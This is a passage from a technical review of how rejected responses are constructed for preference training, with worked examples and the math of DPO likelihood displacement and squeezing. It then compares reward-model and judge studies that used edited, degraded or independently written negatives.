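Asking for obvious faults makes sense when testing a judge. *BabelJudge* (2026), which also tests judges on degraded answers, notes that the labels are valid only if every edit strictly lowers quality. An obvious fault makes that much more likely. For training, a builder may accept a higher risk of wrong labels to get chosen and rejected responses that are closer together, as Corbeil and colleagues did. The Apertus recipe would also make poor near misses after the first round, since each round adds another fault and makes it harder to tell which fault the model is learning to avoid.

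### Editing only when no suitable mistake is available

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) uses real mistakes as rejected responses when possible, and otherwise uses edited copies of the chosen response. The task gives a model two accounts of the same subject, such as two news articles about an accident or two reviews of a research paper. The model has to extract statements on which the accounts agree, statements on which they conflict, and statements that appear in only one. Each kind of extraction is a separate exercise, and the correct list is the chosen response.

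To find a rejected response, the researchers first look at what LLaMA-3.2-1B, a much smaller model than most of those they train, extracted from the same texts. They accept its list if it leaves out correct items, adds wrong ones, or replaces correct items with wrong ones. They don't use lists that are correct, empty or very different in size from the correct one. When items are missing or added, the difference in the number of items can be at most

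$$\Delta_{\max} = \max\big(1, \text{round}(0.25\,|G|)\big)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of items in the correct list. An average example has about eight agreements, so a rejected list can have up to two too many or two too few. It has only about two conflicts, and there the limit of one item amounts to half the answer.

If LLaMA-3.2-1B produces nothing suitable, the researchers edit the correct list by removing, adding or replacing a few items. The wrong items come from the same two texts, so a model can't spot them by their topic. For example, a list of conflicts can include a pair of statements that agree, and a list of statements found in only one account can include one that has a counterpart in the other. If the planned kind of error isn't possible, they replace items instead, and if that fails too, they drop the example.

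They also aim for a fixed mix of errors in each exercise:

| Exercise | Items replaced | Items missing | Items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Conflicts | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Statements in only one account | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Replacements get the largest share because they leave the number of items unchanged, so a model can't identify the chosen response by its length. Length is still partly predictive in the conflicts exercise, where the rejected list has extra items in 40% of pairs and too few in 15%. Preferring the shorter list, and guessing at random when the lengths are equal, would pick the chosen response in 62.5% of pairs. That may do little harm here, since the untrained models tended to report too many conflicts anyway.

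Hossain and Karmaker compared DPO with the best result from prompting alone, using F1, a score that penalizes both missing and wrong items. DPO improved the extraction of agreements in all four models they trained, by 5.6 to 13.9 points, but worsened the extraction of conflicts in three of them. The conflict score of Qwen-3-8B, the largest model, fell from 22.7 to 18.6 with DPO, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the correct lists raised it to 50.8. The correct lists were evidently good enough to learn from, so the problem is probably the pairs or how DPO uses them.

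The researchers suggest that the chosen and rejected responses often differ in only a few items, which may give a weak signal about what to correct. This would apply to edited copies in general, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because the rejected responses also include real mistakes by LLaMA-3.2-1B.

### Where edited copies go wrong

An edit can follow its instruction and still leave the answer as good as before. Four of the twelve error types in the MediPhi prompt concern length, detail or style, and changing these can even help, since a longer answer can be more useful and a shorter one easier to read. If GPT-4o received each type equally often, those four account for a third of the data, or about 43,600 pairs. If a quarter of these edits didn't make the answer worse, the label would be arbitrary in about 8% of all pairs. One advantage of the list is that it includes both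 over-verbosity and brevity, so length alone should be a poor guide to the label.

Other edits do make the answer worse, but with mistakes that models seldom make. Current models rarely misspell common words, for instance, so a planted spelling error mostly trains a model to avoid something it hardly ever does. *LiteSearch-VL* tries to prevent this by requiring GPT-5, which sees the correct step when it writes the rejected one, to make the kind of mistake a small model would make. GPT-5 still has to guess what those mistakes are. Hossain and Karmaker's method relies less on guesswork because its mistakes come from LLaMA-3.2-1B, although the models they train may have different weaknesses.

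Editing can also leave traces. An editing model may write "even though the first tool would be better" before choosing the second, which reveals the mistake. *LiteSearch-VL* forbids such phrases and also forbids including the correct final answer in the rejected step. If such phrases appeared in 20% of edited copies and never in the originals, checking for them and guessing when there were none would identify the rejected response 60% of the time. Less obvious traces are harder to ban, such as a sentence that no longer follows from the one before it, or a change of vocabulary where a different model has edited the text.

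One remedy is to make some responses worse and others better, as Claude Sonnet 4 does with tutors' replies in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026). The original is the chosen response when the edit makes it worse, and the rejected response when the edit makes it better. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, whether a response was edited no longer predicts its label. A model could still learn to tell harmful edits from helpful ones by the traces they leave, but that is closer to what the builder wants it to learn.

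The fault list limits what a model can learn from the data. The MediPhi list has no entry for breaking a format rule or ignoring part of an instruction; its closest entry is misinterpretation. The Apertus list has an entry for each, so it would suit instruction-following better if someone used it to make training pairs. But "ignore format instructions" doesn't specify which rule to break, so the editing model might nearly always break the easiest one, such as by removing the bullet points, and rarely break a word limit. A builder who wants a model to learn 25 types of constraint would probably do best to write an editing instruction for each and set a quota, much as Hossain and Karmaker did for their three kinds of error.

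Making many rejected responses from one original limits their variety. Ten edited copies of the Moon answer, each with a single fault, would share nearly all of its 44 words. They would give a model examples of ten ways to damage one explanation, but none of the other ways an explanation of the Moon's phases can fail. The Apertus procedure produces even less variety, because each version also contains the faults of the previous one.

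Templates have a similar problem. *Understand the Implication* (2025) describes preference data for teaching models to interpret indirect answers, such as a reply that means "no" without using the word. GPT-4o mini wrote the chosen reasoning for each example. The researchers first tried to have a model write the rejected reasoning too, by giving it the wrong interpretation to defend, but then used 50 templates written by a linguist instead. A model could learn to recognize these templates without understanding the indirect answers.

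A builder can get more variety from the same number of generations by editing many chosen responses once each, rather than a few repeatedly. Corbeil and colleagues made each of their 130,852 pairs from a different chosen response, so the pairs cover many subjects and tasks.

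## What does the training loss do with near-copies and with independent negatives?

An edited copy shares most of its text with the chosen response. In DPO, the text before the first edit contributes nothing to the gradient of the loss, so it has no effect on training.

### The DPO gradient

The gradient records how much the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, and a training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, let the margin be $m = \beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference probabilities are constants, so they drop out, and the chain rule gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

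$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_l-\rho_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed terms push the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down, with the same coefficient on both. The $\sigma$ factor in front is the weight from the earlier worked example, the probability the model currently gives to the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that omitting this weight can make the model's output degenerate.

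Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whether its rejected response is an edited copy of the chosen one or an independent answer. At the first step, the two kinds of pair can therefore differ only in the bracketed term.

### Shared openings cancel

Each term in a response's log-probability depends only on the prompt and the text up to that token:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

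Suppose the first $s$ tokens of the two responses are identical. The first $s$ terms are then the same in both sums, and the bracket becomes

$$\sum_{k>s} \nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,k} \mid x, y_{w,<k}) \;-\; \sum_{k>s} \nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_{l,k} \mid x, y_{l,<k})$$

In the basil example, the responses first differ after "Cover the leaves loosely", where the chosen response has "with" and the edited copy has a comma. The terms for all the text before that point cancel, including the whole first bullet point. The words "a plastic bag" appear later in both responses, but they follow slightly different text, so their terms cancel only approximately.

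The position of an edit therefore matters as well as its size. The tone edit to the Moon answer puts "As you should know by now" at the beginning, so nothing cancels exactly, even though the rest of the wording stays the same.

The cancellation also means that fewer tokens have to produce the margin. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 0.5 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 5. If the terms after the comma contribute nothing, the whole difference has to come from the choice between "with" and the comma, and the odds of "with" over the comma must become about 148 times what they were. Two unrelated responses of 40 tokens each could reach the same margin if every chosen token became about 6% more likely and every rejected token about 6% less likely.

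The independent weak answer begins "Basil is a popular herb", so it differs from the chosen response from the first token and no terms in the loss cancel. The training signal spreads over content, layout and tone, and a longer response adds more terms to the sum, so the comma rule gets only a small share of the total.

### How the chosen response can lose probability

Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely even as the loss falls, can occur in a model with only three possible responses, each one token long.

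A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and has a vector $w_i$ for every token it can write. The inner product $w_i \cdot h$ is the token's logit, or raw score. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If $h$ starts at $(0,0)$, all three tokens have probability 1/3. For one-token responses, the bracket in the DPO gradient with respect to $h$ is the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, here $(0,1)$. A step of 0.3 in that direction moves $h$ to $(0, 0.3)$.

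| Token | Vector | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Rejected | (1, −1) | 0.33 | −0.3 | 0.21 |
| Other | (1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

The chosen token is now 1.35 times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin has grown and the loss has fallen. But the chosen token has become less likely, and all the lost probability has gone to a token that wasn't in the pair.

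This happens because the chosen and rejected vectors have the same first coordinate, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the second coordinate, where the third token has the largest value. In general, a small step lowers the chosen token's probability if its vector has a smaller component in the direction of the step than the probability-weighted average of all the tokens' vectors.

Similar pairs can cause displacement, as in this example, but they don't always. If the third token's vector were $(1,0)$, the same step on the same pair would raise the chosen token's probability from 0.33 to about 0.36.

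In edited copies, the words after the edit may also cause displacement. Suppose a shared word has probability 0.95 after the correct text and 0.80 after the faulty text. Training changes the word's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so the upward push in the first context is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push in the second to 0.20. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the downward push outweighs the upward one in both, and the word becomes less likely even in the chosen response. The effect would reverse if the word were more likely after the faulty text.

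### Displacement in real models

Displacement can occur in real models with short responses and almost as little training data as in the toy example. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and both responses were one token long. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and the tokens that gained probability included the opposite answer, "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

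For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that should predict how far the chosen response falls. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, though in low-scoring subsets it rose.

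Razin and colleagues credit *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) with an earlier explanation, that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. Edit distance is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. However, it did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback. When the pairs were sorted by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely in almost all of the subsets. This counts against edit distance as a general predictor, but it is weak evidence about deliberately edited copies, because UltraFeedback probably contains few pairs as close as the two basil answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups blame similar pairs but measure similarity differently.

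CHES depends on the lengths of the two responses, so it doesn't simply measure how much text they share. For an edited copy of about the same length, $H_w$ and $H_l$ are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero. A rejected response on the same subject but twice as long could score much higher, because the inner products between hidden states are nearly always positive. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. To avoid displacement, a dataset builder would therefore have to watch length as well as overlap.

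Their most damaging result came from pairs that a model had written from scratch. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each unsafe prompt twice, and the team marked refusals as better than other answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. DPO on this data was meant only to make the model refuse, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Length-adjusted scores tended to be highest for pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals.

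Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also raised it, but the rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a large loss of data, and it may not be necessary for ordinary instruction-following. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general performance, which suggests that the probability usually shifts to responses about as good as the chosen one.

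### Pushing down text the model would hardly write

Rejected responses that are very unlikely for the model carry a different risk, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Suppose the model is choosing between four tokens at some point in a rejected response, and training pushes one of them down. The table shows the result of a single step of size 1 on the logits, with no upward push on anything.

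| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing a token down raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's own probability, so the most likely token, A, gains the most. D already had almost no probability, but pushing it down also makes B and C less likely, and the probability all three lose goes to A. This is harmful if B is the right word for a good answer. Pushing down A, which the model would often have written, frees probability for B.

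At the first token where the responses differ, DPO's upward push offsets this effect, because both pushes act on the same set of next-token probabilities. After that token, the rejected response has its own contexts, where only the downward push acts directly. In an independent answer, nearly every token comes after that point. In an edited copy, the later contexts are so similar to those in the chosen response that the upward push probably affects them too.

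Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. The chosen responses, the rejected responses and the various others they tracked, such as rephrased versions, all became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they took the most likely next token at each point in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens don't necessarily make a good answer, and the researchers suspect this is why some models start repeating phrases after DPO. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes the same pattern in code tasks.

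The rejected response's probability under the model being trained matters here, and it is separate from how much the response differs from the chosen one. Samples from the model itself are fairly likely by construction, while an answer from another model may not be. In an edited copy with a planted misspelling, most of the text may be quite likely and the misspelled word extremely unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge. After both models had gone through four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

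*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that unlikely rejected responses can work better than likely ones. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They always used correct programs by GPT-4o as the chosen responses and varied only the source of the failing programs used as rejected responses. Every model did better when trained with smaller models' failures than with its own.

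To separate the effect of likelihood from that of the source, the researchers sampled eight candidate programs per prompt from each source and used either the more likely or the less likely ones as rejected responses. They measured likelihood under the 14-billion-parameter student's reference model. The programs selected for a prompt had to pass the same share of tests and be of similar length. Rejecting the less likely programs gave better results for every source. With candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the student solved 63.1% of held-out problems when the less likely programs were rejected and 61.9% when the more likely ones were.

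Cai and colleagues argue that a student model's own failures are often near misses, which differ too little from the correct answer to provide enough contrast. If a task requires `max(xs)`, the wrong answer `min(xs)` isolates the choice between maximum and minimum, while `max(0, max(xs))` uses the right operation and only adds a mistaken lower limit of zero. This argument counts against near misses, but it concerns mistakes the model made itself, and an edited copy can target a more important fault.

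The two sets of experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because Ren and Sutherland measured probabilities during many passes through a small dataset, whereas Cai and colleagues measured accuracy after one pass at a low learning rate. The less likely programs were also still real attempts at programming. When Cai and colleagues replaced them with gibberish of the same length, which no model would write, students of 14 billion parameters or more did about as well as they did after further training on the chosen responses alone, so the gibberish had almost no benefit but did no obvious harm.

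### Changing the loss

Developers can change the loss instead of filtering pairs, so that it no longer rewards a fall in the chosen response's probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why standard DPO allows this fall. The objective behind DPO penalizes drift from the reference model over all possible responses, but the same loss results if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some other response has at least as high a reward, the best solution under this narrower penalty leaves both responses in the pair at no more than about 37% of their reference probability. Their replacement, SquaredPO, strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls, and they report that it performs competitively with DPO.

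The simplest remedy is to add a second loss that raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as in ordinary fine-tuning. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this kept refusals from dropping but increased them less than filtering did. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two losses are hard to balance. With common settings, the added loss pushes up the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. It also keeps pushing after the model has learned to separate the pair, which can move the model far from the reference model.

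DPO-Positive, the method from *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l) - \lambda\max(0,\,-\beta\rho_w)\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cho and colleagues object that a model can still reach the minimum of this loss by driving the rejected response to zero probability, without making the chosen one any more likely. Their own method, bounded DPO, limits how much the rejected response can contribute. It replaces the model's probability for that response with a mixture of the model and the reference:

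$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w - \log(\lambda e^{\rho_l} + 1-\lambda)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the model's share of the mixture. At $\lambda = 0.5$, even a rejected response with zero probability can add only $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the difference in the square brackets, so any further increase has to come from the chosen response. The two situations from the earlier worked example have the same loss under DPO but different losses under DPO-Positive and bounded DPO. The calculation uses $\beta = 0.1$, with $\lambda = 5$ for DPO-Positive and $\lambda = 0.5$ for bounded DPO.

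| Log-ratios | DPO | DPO-Positive | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen +2, rejected −3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Chosen −1, rejected −6 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

All three losses start at 0.69, so under bounded DPO the second situation is worse than no training. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability (here, at least half) as long as the loss never rises.

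They tested the losses on IFEval after training on UltraFeedback. The scores average the strict and loose results, by prompt and by instruction.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO with added fine-tuning loss | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Bounded DPO also came first on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, where the smaller model scored 29.95, compared with 27.45 under DPO. But Cho and colleagues ran each setting once, and with 541 prompts a difference of one or two points on IFEval could be chance. Plain DPO also improved the smaller model's IFEval score from the 23.03 it had after fine-tuning. The pairs were general ones, so the results don't show whether the bound helps with edited copies, where the pressure falls on a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) may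 be more relevant to edited copies. It traces much of the displacement to a small number of tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a term to the loss that reduces such drops.

### Why reward models are different

A reward model's loss has the same form, and its gradient has the same weight in front. The bracket, however, contains the gradients of two scores:

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_R = -\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_l)-r_\phi(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

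Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The network scores the whole response with one number instead of summing token probabilities, so a shared opening does not cancel exactly. Near-copies can still be hard to tell apart, because the network may represent them almost identically.

Likelihood displacement and squeezing, by contrast, are risks only with DPO and similar losses. Both depend on the probabilities of all responses adding up to one, so when one response loses probability, others gain it. A reward model's scores have no fixed total, so the scores of the chosen and rejected responses can both fall without raising the score of any other response. This follows from the form of the losses rather than from an experiment comparing them.

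A reward model can still wrongly favor a third response. If the vectors in the toy example represented whole responses and the score were their inner product with $h$, the same step would leave the chosen response at 0, lower the rejected one to −0.3 and raise the third to 0.6. Reinforcement learning could then steer a language model toward that third response. But the reward model scores responses that the language model generates during reinforcement learning, so developers have a chance to notice the mistake and add a pair that corrects it. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a response outside that set can gain probability without being scored.

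## Which kind of rejected response trains better reward models and judges?

An edited copy is hard to tell from its original, which could make it especially useful for training a reward model or too hard to learn from. Three experiments, one from 2022 and two from 2024, compare rejected responses written with and without seeing a good answer. They used models that are now well out of date, and two of the three changed several things at once.

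### Showing the generator the correct reply

The oldest comparison is about dialogue response selection, in which a model reads a conversation and picks the correct reply from a list of candidates. It scores every candidate, and training raises the correct reply's score relative to the others, so the model works much like a reward model.

In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained selection models on 9,259 everyday conversations. Each conversation was paired with one correct reply, five random ones and five hard negatives, which are wrong replies that share words with the conversation. GPT-3 wrote the hard negatives from a prompt containing two example conversations with wrong replies written by people, followed by a request for "five irrelevant responses containing keywords of the given dialogue context".

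A second version of the prompt also included a relevant reply to the conversation, which the researchers expected to produce harder negatives. A third version had no examples and only described an awkward reply that seems fine at first glance. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the selection model ranked the correct reply first out of six, so guessing would score about 0.17.

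| What GPT-3 received | Test with random wrong replies | Test with hard wrong replies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request and two examples | 0.877 | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| The same, plus a correct reply | 0.857 | 0.940 | 0.898 |
| Description only, no examples | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.796 |

Showing GPT-3 the correct reply made no difference on the hard test and lowered the score on the random test by 0.020, or about 23 of the 1,142 test conversations. That drop could be due to chance, even though each score is an average over three training runs. In another experiment in the paper, the direct request with two examples scored only 0.859 on the random test, about the same as the version with the correct reply. The researchers' expectation was wrong, but these results are only weak evidence that seeing the correct reply does harm.

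GPT-3 had the same task in both versions of this experiment and didn't edit the correct reply in either, so the comparison tests the effect of seeing a good answer, not of degrading one. The mask-and-fill baseline is closer to degradation. It blanks out words in the correct reply and has a smaller language model fill the gaps to suit another conversation. A BERT-based selection model trained on these negatives scored 0.856 on the hard test, compared with 0.937 for GPT-3's negatives and 0.954 for human-written ones. But GPT-3 was a much stronger writer than the gap-filling model, and the examples it was given came from the same collection of human-written negatives as the test, so the lower score may have little to do with editing.

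### Trading label noise for a shift in distribution

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, built whole preference pairs by conditioning one response on the other. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model answers the prompt.
2. The builder decides whether the next response should be better or worse than this one.
3. The model receives the prompt, its first response, that decision and a list of quality aspects. It picks a few aspects and writes a second response that is better or worse on them.
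4. The builder labels the pair according to the decision in step 2.
5. As an optional check, a judge compares the responses, and the builder drops the pair if the judge disagrees with the label.

RMBoost uses both revision and degradation. The researchers wanted the two responses to be clearly different, so it doesn't aim for near misses. For question answering, the aspects it uses are relevance and coherence, factuality, and completeness.

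Their case for the method starts from an ideal dataset, in which a model writes both responses independently and people label them. Each labeled pair in a synthetic dataset then has a weight:

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{p_{\text{ideal}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses and $l$ is the label. A weight of 3 means the synthetic data contains this labeled pair three times as often as the ideal data would. Training on the synthetic data is equivalent to training on the ideal data with each pair counted $w$ times, so the closer the weights are to 1, the smaller the bias.

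In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model samples both responses and a judge labels them, so the texts have the right distribution but some labels are wrong. Suppose people would prefer response A to response B 95% of the time, and the judge reverses the human verdict 10% of the time. The judge then prefers B in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of cases, compared with 5% for people, so the label "B is better" has a weight of 14/5 = 2.8. The weight on this wrong label grows as people prefer A more consistently.

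RMBoost chooses the label in advance, which gives a different weight:

$$w = \frac{p(l)}{p^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)} \cdot \frac{p(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, e)}{p(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The term $p^*$ is the probability that people would give the pair this label, and $e$ is the editing instruction. The second fraction measures the shift in distribution by comparing the probability of the second response given the first with its probability given the prompt alone. Shen and colleagues argue that conditioning on the first response helps when this shift does less harm than the labeling errors that conditioning prevents.

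However, their derivation has a gap. They cancel the label terms by adding a copy of every pair with the responses swapped and the label changed to match. This makes the two labels equally common across the dataset, but people still prefer one response in each pair. If a response meant to be worse turns out better, $p^*$ is close to zero and the weight is very large, as when a judge gets a clear case wrong. The claim of less label noise therefore depends on the edits succeeding.

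The optional check gives some reason to doubt that seeing the first response led to cleaner labels. The judge's choices differed from about 25% of RMBoost's labels but from fewer than 5% of the labels from RLCD, the method with paired good and bad descriptions. These aren't error rates, because the judge makes mistakes too.

The shift in distribution can also be enormous for near-copies. If each of 40 tokens is twice as likely given the original as without it, the second fraction is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. RMBoost's freer rewrites should shift the distribution less. When the researchers estimated the weights with Gemini-Nano-1, a small Google model, RMBoost's median was closer to 1 than that of RLCD, which shifts the distribution of both responses. RMBoost's weights were also more spread out, which the researchers take as a sign of diversity, but the spread also means that some pairs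 are very unlike the ideal data.

### How much better were the reward models?

The researchers generated most of their data with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023. They compared RMBoost with RLAIF, RLCD and West-of-N, which pairs the best and worst of several samples according to a scoring model. They tested reward models on question answering with Wikipedia passages, on UltraFeedback, and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often Gemini-Nano-1, trained as a reward model, picked the response labeled as better in each dataset.

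| Training pairs | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own pairs only | 63.67% | 79.69% | 74.61% |
| Own pairs mixed with RLAIF | 61.33% | 76.17% | 73.83% |
| Own pairs mixed with West-of-N | 60.94% | 88.28% | 75.00% |
| Own pairs mixed with RLCD | 64.06% | 88.67% | 76.56% |
| Own pairs mixed with RMBoost | 67.97% | 90.23% | 77.34% |

RMBoost came first on every task, and results were similar for the other three reward models. With mixed data, RMBoost beat RLCD in eleven of the twelve combinations of reward model and task and tied in the other, with an average lead of about 1.3 points. With synthetic data alone, it won seven, lost four and tied one, and its average lead fell to 0.5 points. RLCD did better on all three tasks when the slightly larger Gemini-Nano-2 was trained only on synthetic data, scoring 61.33% to RMBoost's 60.55% on question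 answering.

These differences are less certain than the two decimal places suggest. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so the team may have tested on only 256 pairs per task. If so, RMBoost beat RLCD on question answering by 174 correct answers to 164, and each score has a standard error of about three percentage points. It is more convincing that the differences point the same way across reward models than that any single lead is large, but the twelve results aren't independent because all four reward models were trained on the same synthetic pairs.

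The researchers also changed parts of the method, again using Gemini-Nano-1 and mixed data.

| Version of RMBoost | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.97% | 90.23% | 77.34% |
| No named aspects | 63.67% | 88.28% | 75.78% |
| No check by a judge | 67.41% | 89.06% | 77.34% |
| First response supplied from fine-tuning data | 68.75% | 89.45% | 79.30% |

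Without named aspects, the model had only general words such as "good" and "bad" to guide the second response, and RMBoost fell below RLCD on all three tasks. Shen and colleagues say that RLCD usually targets a single aspect, but their RLCD prompts for question answering name the same aspects as RMBoost's. So seeing the first response gave RMBoost no advantage when only RLCD had a list of faults. Both methods' question-answering prompts also included a human-written reference answer, so RLCD's bad answers weren't written entirely from scratch.

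Skipping the judge's check made little difference, although the check removes about a quarter of the pairs. Many of the removed pairs may have been labeled correctly, or a moderate amount of label noise may do little harm. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) supports the second explanation. It trains a reward model on labels produced automatically by adding constraints to a prompt step by step, and replacing them with manual labels did not make the model significantly more accurate. Cleaner labels may therefore not be the main reason for RMBoost's results.

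When the first response is supplied, RMBoost only degrades it to make the second. This version did better than the full method on two of the three tasks, though some of the gain probably comes from the quality of the supplied responses. It also needs one fewer generation per pair, which offsets some of RMBoost's extra token use. The full method uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD because its second prompt includes the first response and its outputs are longer.

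The model that writes the pairs also matters. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, Gemini-Nano-1 scored 63.28% on question answering, slightly less than with no synthetic data. Pairs written by GPT-4 raised the score to 66.02%.

### A good answer to an altered instruction

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) compared two ways to get a rejected response, asking for a bad answer and asking for a good answer to a different question. They did this while training Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge that writes out its reasoning before naming the better of two responses.

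Mixtral, another open model, wrote the pairs for 20,582 reasoning prompts from real chatbot users. It first answered each prompt normally, and that answer became the chosen response. Given the prompt and this answer, it then wrote a related prompt with a different meaning and answered the new prompt well. The new answer became the rejected response to the original prompt, like the dried-basil answer. In this version of the method, the generator sees the chosen response but doesn't edit it.

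Mixtral then judged each pair 15 times. The researchers kept one judgment that agreed with the intended label, or dropped the pair if none did, and fine-tuned Llama on those judgments. In later rounds, the newly trained judge replaced Mixtral.

One round of training with answers to altered prompts as the rejected responses raised Llama's RewardBench score from 75.4% to 83.8%. When the rejected responses came from directly requesting a bad answer, the score was 80.7%, a gain nearly two-thirds as large. After five rounds with altered prompts, the score reached 88.3%, compared with 87.0% after four rounds of similar training on human preference labels.

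A difference of 3.1 points on a test of almost 3,000 prompts is probably not due to chance, but the choice of test may account for part of it. RewardBench's harder chat section contains many rejected responses of this same kind, so the training pairs closely match part of the test. Wang and colleagues don't break down the 80.7% by section, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from this match. On MT-Bench, five rounds of training raised the judge's agreement with human verdicts only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

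Altered prompts also produce label noise. In one of the paper's training examples, the prompt asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses answer 35% with the same working, but one calls it a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. In the retained judgment, the judge prefers "percentage difference" as the more specific term, although 35% is the increase from 12,000 to 16,200. The filter can't catch many cases like this, because even if a judge picked winners at random, at least one of its 15 verdicts would match the label more than 99.99% of the time.

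### Seeing the good answer, or having a clear task?

The three comparisons seem to conflict until you look at what else changed between the two kinds of rejected response.

| Comparison | Result when the generator saw a good answer | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-3 prompts | Slightly worse or no different | Nothing |
| RMBoost and RLCD | Usually better with mixed data, mixed results with synthetic data alone | How the model wrote the other response, and whether it could improve a response as well as damage it |
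| Altered prompt and direct request | Better by 3.1 points | The generator wrote a good answer to a new prompt instead of a bad answer to the old one |

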